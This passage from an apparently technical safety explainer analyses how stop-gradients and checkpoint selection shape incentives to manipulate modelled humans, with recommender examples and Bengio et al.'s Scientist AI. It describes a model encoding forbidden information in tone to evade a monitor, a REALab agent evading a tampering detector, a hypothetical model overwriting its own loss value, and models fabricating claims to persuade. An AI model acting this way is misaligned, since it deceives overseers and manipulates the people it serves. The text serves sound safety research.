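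This check works without access to the training code, but it measures what a policy learned, which can differ from what training rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues found this out by accident in an experiment where they reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so that training encouraged the model to mention nationality instead of penalising it. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and encoded it in the summary's tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned the reward. Similarly, a policy could fail to exploit a modelled human's influence on the reward in one run but exploit it in the next, which is a reason to test the updates as well as the behaviour.

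A behavioural test therefore needs a version that ought to fail. For example, an auditor can remove the cut and confirm that the same policy, with the same amount of training, learns to exploit the person. Farquhar and colleagues similarly checked that both training methods tried the unwanted strategies and that only ordinary training reinforced them. In Heath's learned-approval experiment, by contrast, the agents that didn't cheat mostly failed at the task too, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about the incentive.

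Varying the amount of credit for later steps can also show where a hidden incentive appears. In the gridworld where an agent can block a camera and score twice, Farquhar and colleagues increased the number of steps over which the agent optimised. When the overseer's foresight was accurate, the agent behaved as intended at the shortest horizon and blocked the camera at longer ones. With noisier foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without blocking the camera at some horizons.

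Heath's version of this environment includes a narrower check. Its training code limits the horizon by cutting long episodes into short ones, and an automatic test confirms that each reward stays with its own time step. If a reward moved back one step, an action could receive credit for its effect on the next state even though the horizon was set correctly.

### Selection above the gradient

An estimator can pass all these tests and still be part of a training run that rewards influence. Krueger and colleagues showed this by adding *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used the short-sighted update that had passed on its own, but learners in large populations often failed both tests, and more frequent selection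 made failure more likely.

The selection step is an outer loop that compares learners by their results, which include the effects of earlier actions. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to adjust the agent's parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. They kept the inner update as REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. Cooperation returned when T was more than 1 but not when T was 1.

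Population-based training failed even at T = 1, when the outer loop considers only the latest reward. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns ½ in that round, so selection copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy also earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it plays against its own previous defection. Once both have defected for a round, they earn −½ while the cooperators earn 0, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so selecting on the current reward favours cooperators.

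Krueger and colleagues then tried a remedy called *context swapping*. It places each learner in its own copy of the environment and rotates the learners through the copies, so a learner that improves an environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. With context swapping, the results on both unit tests were close to those without an outer loop, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

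The remedy failed in their simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every 10 steps a selection step copied the most accurate ones. Accuracy improved faster with selection than without it, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, selection caused more change when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

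Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and it made learning harder when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies drift apart. Once two groups of users have different interests, a recommender that moves between them faces a different task each time. Simulated conversations would probably have the same problem, since a policy would have to continue a conversation that another policy started. Swapping also can't help when the person reacts within the same turn, because the policy receives the reward before it moves.

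### Auditing everything that selects

Most training runs don't use population-based training, but nearly all involve some selection. In the running example, selection can easily undo a correct cut. Suppose ten policies trained with a working stop-gradient are scattered around θ = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average reward. The reward rises with θ up to 3, so the developer keeps the policy with the largest θ, which is about 1.31 on average.

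Repeated selection weakens the cut more. In this example, the developer copies the winner to all ten places, trains with the cut gradient at a learning rate of 0.1, scatters the policies again and selects again. With 100 updates between selections, the winner is still at about 1.31. With 10 updates it settles at about 1.47, and with one it ends up close to 3, as if there were no stop-gradient.

Early stopping can have the same effect without a population. A policy that starts at θ = 4 passes through 3 on its way down to 1. Apart from a constant reduction due to noise, its average reward rises from 3.5 to 4 and then falls to 2. Stopping when the reward starts to fall, or saving the checkpoint with the highest reward, would return a policy near θ = 3.

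Searching over learning rates for the highest reward is no safer. If the policy starts at θ = 3 and gets 20 updates, it ends at about 1.24 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 2.64 with 0.01. The smaller rate gives the higher reward, 3.9 against 2.5, so the search would choose the one that moves the policy less.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that only makes predictions, and they cover selection explicitly. They want to train the system on a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that a statement is true, without training it to make its predictions come true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a summary from LawZero, where several of them work, illustrates the problem with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

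In practice, *consequence-invariance* means that the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints must not reward, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. Developers may choose checkpoints using only measurements on the fixed dataset, not error after deployment, because a predictor could reduce that error by changing the world. If they later observe what the predictions caused, they may add those observations to the data for a future training run, but not the current one.

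The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones, so by analogy it would forbid ranking checkpoints by a simulated person's reaction. For a policy trained against a modelled human, the closest equivalent is to make every selection with the same corrected score that the updates use. In the running example, selecting on −½(a − 1)² keeps the policy near θ = 1. The developers can still record the full reward, but they shouldn't use it to decide which run to continue, even by hand, because picking the highest of ten reward curves is also an outer loop.

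Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition requires training to treat a predictor the same after future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one example, a number moves up or down at random and the predictions affect which way it goes. Swapping up and down is a valid relabelling, so a predictor that satisfies the definition can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves in place.

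They concede that this requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour alone, and that its exact relationship to the practical rule is still unclear. One training objective they suggest uses a stop-gradient so that errors in predicting the future don't change the system's explanations of the past. They say this is enough for the practical rule, but haven't shown that it satisfies the mathematical definition. Like any stop-gradient, it acts only on backpropagation, so checkpoint selection has to be checked separately.

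An auditor can provide that check by applying the sensitivity test to the whole pipeline, repeating the run with every search and selection step for several values of c and comparing the resulting policies. For the ten policies scattered around θ = 1, choosing the one with the highest reward gives θ of about 1.31 at c = 2, 1 at c = 0 and 0.69 at c = −2, even though every gradient update was correct. Repeating the full run takes a lot of compute for a large model, so it may be more practical to save the candidates from one run, score them again with a modelled person who reacts differently, and see whether the choice changes.

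## What an honoured cut still allows

A working stop-gradient removes the credit for changing the person, but the policy's actions still affect them. It also neither encourages nor discourages behaviour that affects only the person, so other factors determine whether the policy manipulates them.

### Influence that nobody rewarded

Suppose a recommender chooses a, how sensational an article to show. Its reward, −(a − h)², is higher the closer a is to h, the level the reader likes. Readers grow to like what they see, so h = 1 + ca, where c measures how suggestible they are. A reader who sees a completely sober article (a = 0) likes level 1.

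With h detached, the gradient is −2(a − h), which equals 2[1 − (1 − c)a] after we substitute the reader's response. At c = 0.5 this is zero at a = 2, where the reader's preferred level is also 2. The recommender got no credit for moving the reader from 1 to 2, but it still did so because it followed the reader's taste while its recommendations changed that taste.

At c = 1.2, the reader's taste moves further than the recommender does. The gap between them is 1 + 0.2a, so each update toward the reader's taste widens the gap and lowers the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at a = 0, the gap is about 2.2 after 20 updates and about 50 after 100, when the reader likes level 298.

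Without the cut, the gradient also counts the movement of the target, which multiplies it by 1 − c. Starting from a = 0, training ends as follows:

| c | a and h with the cut | a and h without the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | No limit | −5 |

In the middle two rows, the cut doesn't protect the reader at all. The reader ends up in the same place as without the cut, but gets there faster. In the last row, the uncut recommender moves the reader down to −5, where the match is perfect, while the cut recommender never settles.

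With the cut, the end points are performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition that becomes |c| < 1 here. That condition concerns only whether training settles. Stability in Farquhar and colleagues' sense concerns harm, so at c = 0.5 it depends on whether a taste for level 2 is bad for the reader.

Some real algorithms ignore their influence on users without any stop-gradient. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many recommenders assume users' preferences are fixed. One common type, the contextual bandit, learns from the ratings its recommendations receive and treats each rating as a noisy function of fixed preferences. The paper models such an algorithm with users whose preferences change in response to what they see.

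The cut also can't reduce drift below what exposure alone causes. In the simulation Farquhar and colleagues used, even random recommendations shifted preferences. They add that a more accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it shows people the same topics more often. A policy that improves along the direct path can therefore shift people's preferences more. They also describe a worse possibility, in which the content that most interests someone, given their current world view, would also radicalise them. Rewarding interest then selects radicalising content, even though no gradient credits the radicalisation.

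How far people drift depends on how they respond to recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, even random ones. It also studies users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, and draws on the idea that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. In the example, such resistance would lower c. A simulated person with too much resistance would understate how far real people drift.

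Scoring every recommendation against the taste of a reader who saw a = 0 stops the recommender from chasing the reader's changing taste. Training then ends at a = 1 for any c. The recommendation still moves the reader's taste to 1 + c, which is 1.5 or 2.2 in the two cases above, so the recommender now misses it by c.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a more direct remedy. Before deployment, designers train a user model on past interactions, use it to estimate how a new recommender would shift preferences, and penalise shifts outside a safe range. That range might be based on how users' preferences would have changed without the system. In simulated experiments, the learned model effectively estimated users' preferences and their responses to new recommenders.

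Such a penalty works only if its gradient flows through the influence path. Suppose the developer adds −(h − 1)² to the recommender's reward and leaves this copy of h attached. At c = 0.5, training ends at a = 1.33 and h = 1.67. At c = 1.2, training now converges to a = 0.81 and h = 1.97. If the developer detaches this copy too, the penalty has no effect on the pathwise gradient.

### From "not rewarded" to "not done"

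A policy can cause side effects like these without aiming at them. Deliberate manipulation is a separate worry. The main argument against expecting it is that training changes a policy only through its updates. If no update credits the policy for influencing people, its tendency to do so should grow only when something else favours it.

Demski's *Partial Agency* suggests why a predictor might not learn to answer one question slightly worse to make a later one easier. The part of the network that causes the worse answer takes the whole penalty, but every part that can exploit the easier question shares the gain, including parts that took no penalty. Demski compares these other parts to parasites and suggests that the manipulative part may not gain enough to offset that penalty. He concedes that manipulation could survive if the same neural patterns happen both to cause the easier question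 and to exploit it.

In the running example, a policy at θ = 3 has given up two units of task reward to please the person, and the cut gradient of −2 pulls it back. The experiments described earlier also give some support, though they used small systems that learned from scratch. Plain gradient descent passed the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues, and the path-specific agent that acted without random exploration left alone the person on the path.

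The argument is much weaker when the assistant can influence the person without lowering the rest of the reward. Suppose the assistant also chooses a tone, b, which affects only the person, so that h = 2a + 3b and the reward is still −½(a − 1)² + h. The cut gradient for b is exactly zero, so training neither adds flattery nor removes any that was there at the start.

If the assistant samples its tone and the code imputes a constant response, the update for b averages zero but is noisy, so the tone wanders. With one trial per update, a learning rate of 0.01 and unit variance in the sampled tone, b would typically be about 1.7 from its starting point after 10,000 updates.

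### What a pretrained model brings

A language model doesn't start training with a neutral tone. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate. A model that learns to predict their text therefore learns both facts about the world and "the patterns by which agents pursue their goals through language".

The courtroom game of Wei and colleagues provides some evidence that this matters in practice. The models could already sway a stubborn juror before any training in persuasion, and they sometimes fabricated claims. They were instructed to persuade, so this is better evidence of what they could do on request than of what they would do unprompted. A cut would have removed the reward for getting better at persuasion, but probably not the ability they started with.

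The loan experiment in *MONA* also suggests that a model's initial habits can persist against the reward, since the model kept leaving out nationality even when training rewarded mentioning it.

A developer can respond by penalising the direct path. In the example with tone, adding −½b² to the reward brings b to 0 from any starting point. But the developer then has to recognise a manipulative tone well enough to score it, and one reason for using a cut was that such things are hard to specify. Scoring a message for accuracy is easier, and would catch the fabricated evidence but not a misleading selection of true facts.

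### Predicting people and manipulating them

Training behind a cut can also teach a policy new things about people. Suppose the recommender's readers differ, with h = m + ca, and their histories give clues to each person's m and c. For each reader, the recommendation settles at a = m/(1 − c). If two readers both have m = 1, the one with c = 0, who isn't swayed at all, gets a = 1, and the one with c = 0.5 gets a = 2. To serve both well, the recommender has to work out how suggestible each one is. No gradient rewards it for exploiting that knowledge, but anyone trying to manipulate the readers would need the same knowledge.

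This incentive to predict depends on the form of the reward. In the running example, the cut leaves −½(a − 1)², which contains nothing about the person, so the policy has no incentive to model them.

*Iterated amplification*, a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly, raises the same issue. A model learns to imitate the answers a person gives with help from copies of that model. The model is both imitator and helper, but the gradient passes only through the imitator. An incentive to manipulate the person would have to come through the helper, whose answers affect what the person says. But training still rewards the imitator for predicting the person across a wide range of questions.

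The worry is that learning to predict people that broadly is very close to learning how to manipulate them. Good communication also shades into manipulation, so it is hard to permit one kind of reasoning about people and forbid the other. In a task that doesn't involve people, such as designing transistors, an attempt to trick the judge would look very different from ordinary work, so it should be easier to notice.

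The main reply is that how much a system learns about people depends on its task. A system trained to design better transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if a person judges the designs, whereas one trained for sales and marketing will learn a great deal about people. Avoiding human models altogether would also mean giving up learning from human oversight, since a system that learns this way will learn something about its overseers. A budget assistant falls between the two tasks, because it needs to know what people can afford and what confuses them, but may not need to know who gives in under pressure.

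The disagreement is about degree, and the example with two readers supports both sides. The recommender learns how suggestible the readers are, but only because its reward depends on matching tastes that it also changes.

### Goals that reach past the training signal

Another objection is that training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a network that searches for ways to achieve some goal of its own. Demski says the argument about parasites doesn't rule this out. An inner optimizer is one coherent structure, so credit for its successes isn't spread among competitors in the same way. It could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

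In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai describes a model whose goal is a low value in the memory location that stores its loss. Such a model would answer a wide range of questions well, because that is normally the easiest way to lower the loss. If it became capable enough, it might instead output text that exploits a flaw in the surrounding software to overwrite the stored value.

Another commenter would be very surprised by this, because they expect training to produce goals that are simple to specify from the model's inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain instead of a wish to spread their DNA. The reply is that a simple goal would score slightly worse on varied data, so enough further training might favour the more dangerous goal.

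In another thought experiment, a third contributor suggests that a good goal could also change after training. A system that aims at accurate answers might notice that they always match what that memory location contains, and begin to pursue the contents instead.

At c = 0.5, a recommender that tries to guess the modelled reader's taste and one that tries to make the taste and the recommendation agree both settle at a = 2, so training doesn't distinguish them. They could behave differently if the system later gained another way to change the reader's taste, such as a chat window.

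The running example separates the two kinds of goal. A policy that acts on a wish to please the person moves above θ = 1 and loses task reward, so the cut update corrects it. This requires the policy to act on the goal during training, so the update can't correct a policy that pursues the goal only after deployment.

### Errors in the human model

A detached response still enters the reward as a number, and that number can be wrong. With the earlier reward, −½(a − 1)² + ah/8, training with a stop-gradient and an accurate simulated person, h = 2a, ends at θ = 1.33. If the simulated person instead responds twice as strongly as a real one, so that h = 4a, training ends at θ = 2. Training with an accurate simulated person and no stop-gradient would end at the same value, so the simulator's error undoes the effect of the stop-gradient even though no gradient passes through the response.

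The direct score can also have errors, especially if it comes from a model trained on human ratings. If that model overrates forceful recommendations by half a unit of reward per unit of a, training in the original running example ends at θ = 1.5 even with a perfect cut. The policy can exploit this error without influencing the simulated person. The self-praise that the Qwen team found in its world model's predictions is a practical example.

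A run with either error can still pass the sensitivity test for leaks, because the test doesn't check whether the response or the evaluator is accurate. Finding these errors requires a comparison with real people.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues formalise the argument that a system won't pursue what training never rewards, and apply it to the predictor in their proposed Scientist AI. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. A separate guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that seems likely to raise the chance of a specified harm by too much.

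They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing nothing. They then group predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

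The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. To show why R might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

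An inner optimizer would make the errors dependent, because a single goal could produce all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in a million had such a goal and could carry it out, R would be at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because errors from an inner optimizer and errors from ordinary inaccuracy would both have to form a coordinated pattern. Such a pattern should be rare among predictors with the same loss. Training without any signal about consequences could favour it only if it happened to correlate with something the training does reward, such as accuracy. Demski's point about coherent structures is a reason to doubt that this correlation would be weak, because a network that plans might also predict well.

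As a further defence, they require the system to explain its predictions through plain-language statements whose probabilities it also estimates. A hidden goal should therefore either appear in the explanations or cause inconsistencies that raise the loss. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since some of what a network represents may never appear in words.

The paper contains no experiments but suggests some. Researchers could search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, or check whether quantities that the optimiser uses, such as gradients, help to identify them. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, though failing to find any would not prove it.

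The proposal also differs from a stop-gradient in how it handles forecasts that affect their own outcome. When several forecasts would each prove accurate once announced, code outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit, auditable rules, which may favour the one with the least expected harm. In the bank example, such a rule could choose the 10% forecast, whereas with a stop-gradient the forecast depends on the starting point. Both methods influence depositors, but with the rule, someone has chosen the influence openly. Applying the rule requires the predictor to estimate what would happen if it gave each possible forecast, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe making such estimates accurately as an open problem.

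Little of this safety argument carries over to a policy with a cut through a modelled human. The policy still gets reward for changing the world, for example by improving a spreadsheet, so it is indifferent only to the person's response. It also usually starts as a pretrained language model, which Bengio and colleagues rule out for their predictor. And their argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a single misleading message can manipulate someone.

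The guardrail is easier to adopt. A developer could have a separate model estimate how each message would affect the person and block the worst ones after deployment, when the estimates can no longer change the policy. Penalising the policy during training for messages the guardrail would block is riskier, because the policy could learn to evade the guardrail, as an agent in REALab did with a tampering detector.
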